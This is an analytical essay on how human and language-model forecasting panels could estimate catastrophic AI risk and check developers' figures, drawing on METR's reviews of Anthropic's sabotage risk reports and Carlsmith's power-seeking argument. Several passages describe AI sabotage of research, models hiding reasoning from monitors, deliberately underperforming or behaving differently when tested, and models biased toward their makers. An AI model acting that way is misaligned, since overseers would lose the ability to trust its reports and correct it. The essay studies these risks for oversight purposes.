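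Some of this time is avoidable. The XPT's four months of debate changed few minds, and Peter McCluskey, one of its superforecasters, thought the discussion had very little left to offer after a couple of weeks. Ending the debate then would have lost little, although the organisers would still have needed time to recruit people, write the questions and prepare the briefing.

LEAP avoids most of that preparation because its members have already signed up. Its ninth survey was open for about three weeks.

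AI companies release models faster than most panels can assess them. A panel that started assessing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at the end of February 2026 and took four months would have reported in late June. By then METR had published test results for a preview of Mythos, and Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. The biosecurity panel had a similar problem, since OpenAI's o3 matched the virologists within months of the survey.

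Current law doesn't require developers to wait for a panel. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both call for risk assessments, but Jackson and colleagues point out that they largely leave the method open. If a future law required a panel before release, the deadline would determine which kind was possible. A standing panel could probably answer a few questions within 30 days, but a new Delphi panel could not. Without such a law, a panel's estimate will often arrive after the release, when it can still influence safeguards but can't help recall copies the public has downloaded.

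### A budget for sixty panels

Suppose a regulator wants a separate panel for each new model from five developers, each of which releases four models a year, and for each of three areas of risk: biology, cyberattacks and loss of control. That makes 60 panels a year. With 30 people on each, the fees depend on how long they work and what they charge:

| Hours per person | Hourly rate | Fees per panel | Fees for 60 panels |
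|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $150 | $54,000 | $3.24 million |
| 12 | $300 | $108,000 | $6.48 million |
| 40 | $150 | $180,000 | $10.8 million |
| 40 | $300 | $360,000 | $21.6 million |

FRI asked XPT participants for roughly 40 hours of their time. Twelve hours might be enough for a handful of questions, but not for a detailed risk model. For a single ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues asked each expert for 50 estimates in each of two rounds, each with a range, a level of confidence and a written reason. In 12 hours, an expert could spend about seven minutes on each estimate, with no time left for reading or discussion.

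These figures leave out staff costs. If each panel needed three months of one person's work, at $15,000 a month, the cheapest panel would cost $99,000 instead of $54,000. The annual total would be $5.94 million, and the regulator would need 15 full-time employees.

This is a lot of money for a research institute. Good Ventures' listed grants give FRI $3.36 million a year for all its projects, which would barely cover the cheapest set of fees. For an AI developer, it is a small sum. GPT-4, which is now more than three years old, seems to have cost about $60 million to train, and the fees for all 60 panels would be about 5% of that.

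The regulator could save money by updating old estimates. It could hold a full 12-hour panel once a year for each developer and area of risk, then ask the same people to spend three hours on each of the next three models. This would cut fees from $3.24 million to about $1.4 million. But panellists would remember their previous answers and might change them too little when a new model was very different.

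### Running out of experts

Money may not be the main constraint. The nine cybersecurity experts who joined Murray and colleagues' panel were only 21% of those invited.

If half of each 30-person panel were domain experts, the regulator would have 900 expert places to fill across 60 panels. If each expert served on four panels a year, which would take 48 hours, it would need 225 experts, or 75 for each area of risk. If 21% of invitees accepted, it would have to invite about 360 people in each area. They would all need to understand both AI and a subject such as virology, and none could have a financial stake in the developer.

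Existing panels haven't come close to this. Williams and colleagues found 46 experts for one biosecurity survey, but the regulator would need 20 biology panels every year. In Halstead and Righetti's worm survey, the number of experts halved between the two waves, while the number of superforecasters stayed the same. Experts who do take part also get tired or busy. Those on the ransomware panel left about 13% of the fields for written reasons blank.

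Higher fees would persuade some people to join, but they can't quickly produce more virologists who understand language models. The regulator could give more places to superforecasters, which seems reasonable for questions about what governments or criminals want to do. It could also reuse the same few experts. But if those experts shared a mistaken belief about how attackers work, all 20 panels in their area would repeat the mistake, and the agreement between panels would make it look well supported.

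### How a machine panel works

Murray and colleagues turned to language models because their nine scenarios required thousands of estimates. Lorenz and Fritz developed the idea further in Scalable Delphi, first released in February 2026. In their method, one AI model plays all the panellists and the person who runs the panel.

The researchers write five short descriptions of experts. For cybersecurity, these include a specialist in defending networks, someone who takes malicious software apart and a former intelligence analyst. The model receives the evidence once with each description and produces an estimate and a reason each time. It then summarises the five answers without names. In the second round, it receives the summary and revises each estimate. The panel's answer is the average of the revised estimates.

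Reproducing the ransomware study this way took about eleven minutes and cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. At the higher price, 60 such panels would cost about $4,500. FRI's chief executive expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster. The price has already fallen by more than that, but it is still uncertain whether the forecasts are good.

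Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method on questions with known answers. They took three benchmarks that measure how well AI systems perform hacking tasks, hid one system's score, and asked the panel to predict it from the other scores and a description of the system. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.87 and 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because simple rules can also do well. On BountyBench, predicting the average score for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79. For the other two benchmarks, Lorenz and Fritz tried only one simple rule, which was to predict the average of all the other systems' scores. Its correlation is always exactly −1, because leaving out a high score lowers the average of the rest, so almost any forecaster would beat it.

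Other results are more convincing. On the Cybench benchmark, the panel's predictions were off by less than five percentage points on average. When the researchers asked the models to recall the scores without any evidence, the average error was 19 points for GPT-5.1 and 13 for Opus 4.1, so the panel wasn't just recalling published results. When the researchers removed the systems' names and descriptions, the correlation on Cybench fell to around zero or below. The models were therefore using the evidence. But predicting one AI system's test score from other systems' scores is much easier than predicting how many criminals will use AI or what they will do with it.

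### Agreement with people is not accuracy

Lorenz and Fritz also compared the machine panels with human ones. In an earlier SaferAI study, two groups of experts estimated the chance that an attacker using AI that could solve certain hacking puzzles would succeed. The two groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first group's by 5.0 points. Lorenz and Fritz present this as encouraging because the model was closer to one human panel than the two human panels were to each other.

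GPT-5.1's closeness to the first group proves little, because the two groups were 16.6 points apart and nobody knows which was right. GPT-5.1 was within 5.0 points of the first group, so it must have been at least 11.6 points from the second. On one puzzle, both models gave much higher estimates than the people did (51–61% against 30–39%). The human experts had noticed that this puzzle took a long time to solve but wasn't especially difficult, so its solving time exaggerated how capable an AI would have to be to solve it.

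In the ransomware study, the machines and the experts gave similar probabilities but often very different quantities. The table shows median estimates for AI that could solve the study's hardest puzzle. The last row is the product of the two medians, so it is only a rough total.

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
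| Attempts per attacker in a year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts in a year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

A regulator that used Opus 4.1 would expect about 19 times as many attacks as one that used GPT-5.1. Both models' estimates accounted for the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a limited number of victims, but differed widely on how many attackers would remain. The models' written reasons don't explain the difference.

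Murray and colleagues got the opposite result when they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts in the same scenario. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when quantities are multiplied. If two estimates are each 70% lower, their product is about one-eleventh as large, and the human experts sometimes predicted an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the model did. One Anthropic model therefore estimated far more risk than the experts and another estimated far less, though the two teams also used different instructions, which may account for part of the contrast.

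For some parts of the scenario, Sonnet 4.5 estimated that AI able to solve a harder puzzle would help attackers less than AI able to solve only the easier ones. This was a logical mistake, since the instructions said that the more capable AI could solve all the easier puzzles too. The human experts' combined estimates didn't have this problem. Sonnet's total was also lower than the human average, but that isn't necessarily a mistake. The human average was high partly because of a few extreme possibilities, which the experts may have exaggerated.

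A third comparison used experts' estimates, published by Jonathan Bamber and colleagues in 2019, of how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050, under strong warming, both machine panels predicted about 65 millimetres and the experts about 120. For 2300, the two machine panels' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. In all three comparisons, the machines' estimates were close to people's when the answer was near a known starting point and diverged as the questions moved further from it. A question about a catastrophe that kills 800 million people is very far from any known starting point.

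### Where AI forecasters stand against superforecasters

Forecasts of ordinary events provide a more direct test, because they can eventually be checked against what happened. FRI runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts with a set that superforecasters made in 2024. In a report on LEAP's fifth wave, published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' 2024 results by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033.

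FRI called the superforecasters the most "bullish" group on automated forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many of them expected AI to win early because of how the benchmark works, and didn't think a win would mean AI had become the better forecaster. The superforecasters answered one set of questions in 2024, while AI systems answer new ones. FRI adjusts the scores for difficulty, which adds uncertainty. Many of the questions are about weather, sport or financial prices, where quick access to data helps more than judgement.

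FRI also tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one of them may eventually beat the standard by luck. If a system slightly below the standard had an independent 2% chance of beating it in each round, it would have a 41% chance of at least one lucky win in a year of 26 rounds. With several such systems, a lucky win would be very likely. FRI could deal with this by requiring a system to stay ahead over many rounds.

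When Good Judgment published its reply, superforecasters still led the overall ranking. On questions taken from prediction markets, the best AI system's error score was almost 50% higher than theirs. But FRI's chief executive has said that AI could catch up with the best human forecasters in roughly a year if the trend continues, and Hindustan Times has reported that AI already beats some of them.

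Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a commercial reason to doubt that AI can replace them, and FRI has a reason to promote ForecastBench, its own benchmark. Good Judgment's technical objections still seem sound, and most of them came from superforecasters. But superforecasters' record also comes from short-term questions, so an AI system that beat them on ForecastBench would be at least as well tested on catastrophes as they are.

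### Five personas, one model

A machine panel can have as many members as its organisers like, but if they are all copies of one model they will tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians can express this as an effective number of independent forecasters. If *n* equally skilled forecasters have errors with a correlation of *ρ* between each pair, their average is as accurate as that of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

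forecasters with independent errors. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 among copies of a model and 0.3 among people. Five copies are then worth 1.2 independent forecasters, and 100 copies are worth 1.25. Thirty people are worth about three. The correlations are invented, but they show why adding copies achieves almost nothing once the first few have answered.

Lorenz and Fritz's measurements suggest that copies are very alike. In the first round of the ransomware study, different personas on the same model gave answers 2.4 percentage points apart, while the same persona on different models gave answers 4.8 points apart. After the personas saw the summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models hardly changed, at 4.4. In another test, replacing the cybersecurity experts with five identical superforecasters moved the panel's average by only two or three points.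 Close agreement within a machine panel is therefore a poor guide to how uncertain its answer is. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking instead at the first round and at the disagreement between different models.

The ambiguous question in the ransomware study shows how copies of one model can make the same mistake and pull a correct answer toward theirs. The experts' worksheet said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question was about the size of a ransom when a victim pays. Four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. The fifth Opus 4.1 persona read the question correctly and initially answered $575,000. After seeing the others' average, it called itself an outlier and lowered its answer to $275,000. The fifth GPT-5.1 persona also read the question correctly, but it kept its answer and explained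 what the others had probably misunderstood.

Human panellists also move towards the group, even when answers are anonymous. With the machine panel, though, the researchers could read the models' working, find the misreading, rewrite the question and run the panel again the same day. With clearer wording, every persona's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000. An organiser could test questions this way for less than $100 before recruiting any people, which might keep a $54,000 human panel from answering the wrong question.

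Rerunning a model costs little, and this has other uses even if the model's estimates are wrong. Organisers can remove one piece of evidence at a time to find out which pieces affect the answer, then make sure the human panel examines those carefully. They can also add new evidence to an old study. When Lorenz and Fritz gave ice-sheet measurements from after 2018 to GPT-5.1, its estimates of sea-level rise fell by 11% to 28%. People could do this too, but they would remember their earlier answers, and organisers would have to pay them again.

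### When a model judges its maker

SaferAI and Lorenz and Fritz both used models from leading AI developers. If a regulator used Claude to estimate the risk from Anthropic's next model, the panel would not be independent of the company whose figure it was checking, because Anthropic trains Claude and decides how it discusses AI risk. This would be true even if nobody at the company intended to influence a particular forecast. Using a competitor's model would introduce a different conflict of interest. A model might also tamper with safety research, a danger Anthropic itself considers, so it would be unwise to let a model help estimate how likely it is to do so.

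Nobody seems to have measured whether models favour their makers when they estimate risk. An organiser could test this fairly easily by giving a model the same evidence several times and changing only the developer's name. If Claude put the risk at 0.1% for a system labelled as Anthropic's and 0.3% for the same system labelled as OpenAI's, the organiser would know that the name had affected the answer, but not which answer was better. Hiding all the names would prevent this, but the evidence would have to describe the system well enough to make up for the missing name.

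A regulator may be able to use models that anyone can download instead of a leading developer's. Lorenz and Fritz also tested two such models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, which predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 did. The regulator could run them on its own computers, so a developer's confidential test results would never reach a rival. Using models from several companies would also reveal disagreements like the one over the number of ransomware attackers.

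Different companies' models may still share errors, because they are trained on much of the same text. That text probably includes Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate and the results of the XPT. FRI can leave earlier estimates out of a briefing for people, some of whom won't have seen them. A language model's training data probably already contains them, so when the model puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, the organisers can't easily tell whether it is repeating an earlier estimate or producing a new one.

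## How would a panel check one developer's figure?

A panel could check a developer's figure by estimating the risk before seeing the developer's safety evidence, again after seeing it, and a third time after learning what the developer concluded. No panel seems to have done this for a named AI model, partly because developers rarely publish a probability to check. In similar exercises, superforecasters have re-estimated each step behind one philosopher's figure for AI catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with access to confidential material.

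### Superforecasters and Carlsmith's argument

Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* concerns AI systems that can plan and understand the world well enough to gain power over people. Carlsmith divided the argument that such systems would cause a disaster into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these probabilities gave about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070.

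Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review the report and estimate each premise. In September 2022, 21 of them answered alone. They then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and in May 2023 everyone could revise their answers a final time. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) compares the final medians with his own estimates:

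| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do damage on the scale of $1 trillion | 65% | 25% |
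| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **1%** |

The superforecasters thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did. Their medians for those three multiply to 42%, and his estimates to 21%. For the last three, theirs multiply to 0.5% and his to about 25%. So they were more inclined than Carlsmith to think that people would build dangerous AI, but much more confident that it wouldn't end in catastrophe. The overall figures, 5% for Carlsmith and 1% for the superforecasters, don't show this.

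The last premise is partly a question of ethics, and Carlsmith says this makes him less willing to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing the superforecasters' median of 40% with his 95% raises the product of their medians from 0.2% to 0.5%. Their median for the whole argument was higher still, at 1%. The two figures can differ because the medians for each premise don't have to multiply to the median for the whole argument. The survey also asked reviewers whether their direct estimate of a catastrophe differed from the product of their answers.

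Ten of the original 21 superforecasters had expertise in AI. In the first, private round, their median estimate for the whole argument was 0.15%, compared with 0.35% for those without such expertise who gave a usable number. The difference is small given that answers in each group ranged from 0.1% or less to more than 10%. The groups reached their totals differently, though. The AI specialists thought it more likely that safe systems would be much harder to build (a median of 65% against 40%), but less likely that this would lead to damage on the scale of $1 trillion (13.5% against 40%). They also gave a much lower probability that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe (20% against 97%). With about ten people in each group, one or two different recruits could have changed any of these medians noticeably.

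A dozen other reviewers, including AI safety researchers and philosophers, had answered a very similar survey. Their median was around 3%, but their answers ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, so knowing more about AI evidently doesn't lead people to agree.

The exercise has some weaknesses as a model for checking a developer's figure. The superforecasters were reviewing a report that contained Carlsmith's own probabilities, so we can't know what they would have estimated without seeing them. Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, paid for the project. Carlsmith also made small corrections to the published data after talking to Good Judgment. One superforecaster had given two sets of answers for two definitions of a term, and another had entered 0.01% where the written review implied something else. The corrections look reasonable, but when a panel checks a developer's figure, someone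 other than the developer should correct the data.

Carlsmith moved his estimate only somewhat towards the superforecasters'. He found their written arguments mostly unpersuasive and wasn't sure how much their record on short-term questions should count for long-term ones. A developer could give the same reasons for discounting a panel's estimate, and they would be fair if the panel published only numbers.

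### What METR saw, and what it concluded

In autumn 2025, Anthropic released a pilot report on whether its deployed models might sabotage people's work in ways that lead to a later catastrophe. It called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and published two reviews of the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from tests and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's abilities. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability and that the model had not deliberately done badly on tests. METR arranged to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had completed only one interview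 when it published the review.

Anthropic relies partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to leave it out while still acting on it. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model to do this. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A panel that had read only the first answer would have relied on a mistaken assurance.

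METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating. Its main objection was that the model might reason about bad goals without showing it in the tests. METR wrote that this possibility "slightly reduced our confidence" in the conclusion, which could mean a fall from 99% to 98% or from 95% to 80%. METR also agreed that each of nine routes to sabotage added little to the risk of catastrophe. If "little" meant up to 0.1% for each route, the nine together could add about 0.9%.

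METR has since reviewed other reports. METR (2026) covers two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR had access to an unredacted text for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later version and again rates the quality of the evidence and reasoning. That spring, METR also saw unpublished material when it reviewed Anthropic's "very low" rating for the risk from automated research. Anthropic's argument included a survey, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites METR's earlier work on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. It adds that the argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. None of these reviews seems to give a probability.

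METR's reviews are much better informed than any panel's forecast so far, but METR read Anthropic's conclusion about the size of the risk before reaching its own. That is a normal way to check an argument, though it means we don't know what METR would have concluded from the evidence alone.

### A procedure with three estimates

A panel could combine the superforecasters' probabilities with METR's access to evidence:

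1. The organisers fix the event, the period and the world to compare with, and the developer submits its figure under seal.
2. The organisers recruit the panel without letting the developer choose anyone.
3. Panellists privately estimate the risk before seeing the developer's evidence or figure.
4. The organisers show them the safety evidence.
5. Panellists privately estimate again.
6. The organisers reveal the developer's figure and its reasoning.
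7. Panellists estimate a last time.
8. The organisers publish all three sets of estimates, with the reasons for them.

The developer's sealed figure has to answer the same question as the panel's. For a model called X, the question might be: "What is the chance that people's use of X during 2027 causes an incident by the end of 2029 that kills at least 50 people, and that would not have happened if X had stayed unreleased and every other model had stayed available?" The answer is X's marginal risk. A regulator interested in the absolute risk would ask a separate question without the last condition.

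Anthropic's existing claims are too vague for this purpose. According to METR, Anthropic argued in its pilot report that its models didn't pose a "significant" risk of autonomous actions that contribute "significantly" to a later catastrophe. Murray and colleagues point out that predictions worded this way are much harder to prove wrong than numerical ones. They contrast them with American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

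A developer may refuse to give a single number, which could look falsely precise or come up later in court, and instead give a band, such as 0.01% to 0.1%. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Anna Wisakanto and others that uses such bands, spread over many orders of magnitude. Bands are easier to agree on, but they would hide a twofold or threefold disagreement between the developer and the panel.

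Submitting the figure under seal matters because a developer that knew the panel's median could move its own figure closer to it before publishing. A regulator could hold the sealed figure at almost no cost.

### Choosing panellists with few ties to the industry

The organisers should choose the panel, though the developer could object to someone for a stated reason, such as a job with a competitor. The organisers should publish any objection they accept, because otherwise a developer could remove its critics one at a time.

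People who work for the developer, hold its shares or depend on its grants shouldn't give estimates. Employees of rival companies also have a conflict of interest, since they might gain if the model looked dangerous. Murphy and colleagues included industry staff in LEAP, which is reasonable for forecasts about AI in general but less suitable for judging one company's model. Money from outside the industry can also influence people, since a researcher paid by a foundation worried about AI may find it awkward to report that a model is safe.

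Strict rules would exclude many of the people who understand the largest models best, and qualified experts are already scarce. The panel can still draw on some of their knowledge by letting them answer factual questions in writing without giving estimates. If the organisers still need some panellists with ties to the industry, they can publish the median both with and without those panellists' answers. Suppose six of 30 panellists have such ties and give the six lowest answers. Leaving them out would move the median from between the 15th and 16th answers to between the 18th and 19th. This check takes almost no work, though in a small group it might reveal who gave which answer.

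### The blind estimate

For the first estimate, panellists would read the question and a short neutral description of the model, including roughly what similar models can do. This estimate would be poorly informed, but it would record what panellists believed before the developer could influence them, which nobody could reconstruct later.

The estimates are hard to keep blind if the model is already famous. Panellists may have read that the company rates the risk as "low", and the earlier evidence on anchoring suggests that even experienced professionals would struggle to ignore that rating. The organisers would do better to collect the first estimates before the developer publishes its report. If they can't, they could leave out the model's name, ask afterwards whether panellists recognised it and knew its rating, and report separately the answers of those who didn't. This takes little time,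 but on a panel of 30 it may leave too few answers to support a conclusion.

### Who writes the briefing?

The developer ran most of the tests, so it will supply most of the evidence. If it also writes the summary, it can choose which results come first and which appear in an appendix. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried about developers highlighting their successes but not their failures. They also worried that test results are hard to compare without standard templates, and that models might recognise tests and behave differently in them.

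The way a developer breaks down the problem can affect its estimate, even if the breakdown is honest. One reviewer of Carlsmith's original report objected that listing the steps to catastrophe leads people towards low estimates. If six things must all go wrong to cause a catastrophe and each has a 50% chance, the risk is 1.6%. If six things must all go right to avoid one and each has a 90% chance, the risk is 47%. People may find both sets of numbers reasonable until they see the totals. A developer that lists only the steps an attacker would have to complete has therefore chosen a method that tends to make its model look safer.

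The organisers should write the briefing themselves from the developer's documents and remove ratings such as "very low". They could also pay a critic to write a reply of equal length that points out missing tests and alternative explanations. METR's list of assumptions would be a good starting point, and METR has used a similar list with OpenAI for GPT-5. Independent tests of the model would be better still, if the developer allowed them.

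All of this takes time. METR's review of the pilot report took about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October 2025, without a panel. The documents also changed during the review. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 problems and the final one listed 12, largely because Anthropic had fixed some of them. The fixes improved the report, but a panel can't estimate from evidence that changes between rounds, so the organisers would have to freeze the file on a set date and record any later additions.

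### Confidential evidence

Some of the most useful evidence is secret. The passages Anthropic removed from the public version of its pilot report covered how it trains its models, how it filters their training data, and how one generation differs from the next. METR agreed that publishing these details could help competitors.

Everyone on a small panel could sign a confidentiality agreement and see the whole file. METR began much like this, with a small team that could discuss the report only among themselves and with Anthropic. In return, Anthropic could read METR's review before publication. According to METR, it understood that Anthropic would check only for leaks, and Anthropic asked for no changes. A panel should put such a limit in writing, because a company that dislikes the estimate may not keep to an informal understanding. The agreement could give the developer ten days to object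 to particular facts, but not to probabilities or conclusions.

On a larger panel, perhaps eight of 30 members could see the secret material. They would summarise it for the others and state whether anything they had to leave out would change the answer. METR did something similar for the public when it checked that Anthropic had marked every redaction and named those that mattered to its assessment. Jackson and colleagues also favour disclosure in tiers. The disadvantage is that the other 22 members would have to trust these eight. The organisers can report the two groups' estimates separately to show whether the secrets made a difference, but with only eight people in one group, chance could easily produce a twofold gap.

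### Dangerous biological information

With biological weapons, panellists' reasons can be dangerous as well as the evidence, because a panellist who explains why a model would help an attacker may describe an unpublished method.

The XPT's organisers faced this problem in 2022. Williams reports that they kept the questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament and asked them only in surveys before and after it. In those surveys, participants gave probabilities but no written reasons. Fourteen less sensitive biology questions, on topics such as laboratory leaks and state weapons programmes, stayed in the tournament.

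This prevented participants from writing down dangerous ideas, but the lack of written reasons also left a large disagreement unexplained. In the final survey, the median estimate for the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 was 1% among biorisk experts and 0.01% among superforecasters. Yet the superforecasters expected slightly more laboratory leaks that kill at least 1,000 people by 2050 than the experts did (0.68 against 0.5). Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, which makes the disagreement about extinction even harder to explain.

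A panel assessing one model could avoid some of this loss by dividing the question. A few virologists with security clearance would judge whether the model helps with the dangerous laboratory steps, and keep their reasons in a secure file. The other panelists would estimate how many people might try, whether they could get round the model's safeguards and how well health authorities would respond. A biosecurity specialist would check this second group's reasons before they are published. Readers would see most of the argument, but would have to trust the virologists about the part that probably depends most on the AI.

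### What the three medians would show

Suppose 30 panellists complete the procedure for a model whose developer has submitted a figure of 0.05%. All the numbers here are invented:

| What panellists have seen | Median | Middle half of the answers | Median compared with the developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral description | 0.5% | 0.05%–3% | 10 times as high |
| The safety evidence as well | 0.2% | 0.04%–0.8% | 4 times as high |
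| The developer's figure and reasoning as well | 0.15% | 0.05%–0.4% | 3 times as high |

The safety evidence lowered the median from 0.5% to 0.2%, a factor of 2.5. Disclosure of the developer's figure and reasoning lowered it by a further quarter, to 0.15%. On a logarithmic scale, the first drop makes up about three-quarters of the total change.

Only the fall to 0.2% is clearly due to evidence. Panellists hadn't seen the developer's figure when they gave that estimate, so it can't have pulled them down. They had seen it by the time they gave the 0.15%. Some may have found a good argument in the developer's reasoning, while others may have drifted towards 0.05% without noticing or assumed that the company knew best. Any of these would lower the median.

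The fall from 0.5% to 0.2% measures the effect of the developer's evidence only if panellists give their second estimates privately, before they discuss it. Otherwise, persuasive colleagues may account for part of the change. The developer must also hand over all its evidence at that stage. If it mentions a reassuring test only later, with its reasoning, the panel will receive new evidence and the developer's figure together, and their effects will be hard to separate. A fall caused by the evidence could still be unjustified, because the panel could have responded sensibly to a file that left out the developer's worst results.

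Giving half the panel the developer's reasoning without the number would help separate the effect of the argument from anchoring on the number, but a panel of 30 is too small to detect a 1.33-fold difference reliably. For most panels, it seems more practical to treat 0.2% as the independent estimate and 0.15% as a sign of how persuasive the developer was.

Medians of 0.5%, 0.5% and 0.1% would mean that the safety tests changed the panel's estimate little and that nearly all the change came after panellists learned the developer's view. A regulator should then be suspicious of the apparent agreement between the panel and the developer. Medians of 0.5%, 0.8% and 0.8% would mean that the evidence alarmed the panel and the developer's explanation did not reassure it.

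### What to publish

A change in the median doesn't show how many panellists changed their answers. With 30 panellists, two people in the middle could move it from 0.2% to 0.15% while everyone else stayed put. The organisers should publish each panellist's three answers without names, so that readers can count how many went up, went down or didn't move, and should include the reasons beside the answers wherever secrecy allows. In Good Judgment's project, four of the 21 original reviewers declined to make their reviews public, so before the first round the organisers should get every panellist's agreement to publish.

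The regulator also needs to decide in advance how large a gap matters. In the invented example, the second round's answers are so spread out that recruiting a different 30 people could easily move the median by a factor of two or three. The developer's 0.05% also lies just inside the middle half of the answers. A fourfold gap is therefore weak evidence that the developer is wrong. The regulator might sensibly require a written reply only when the panel's second median is more than ten times the developer's figure. The developer would then have to answer the panel's main reasons before releasing the model.
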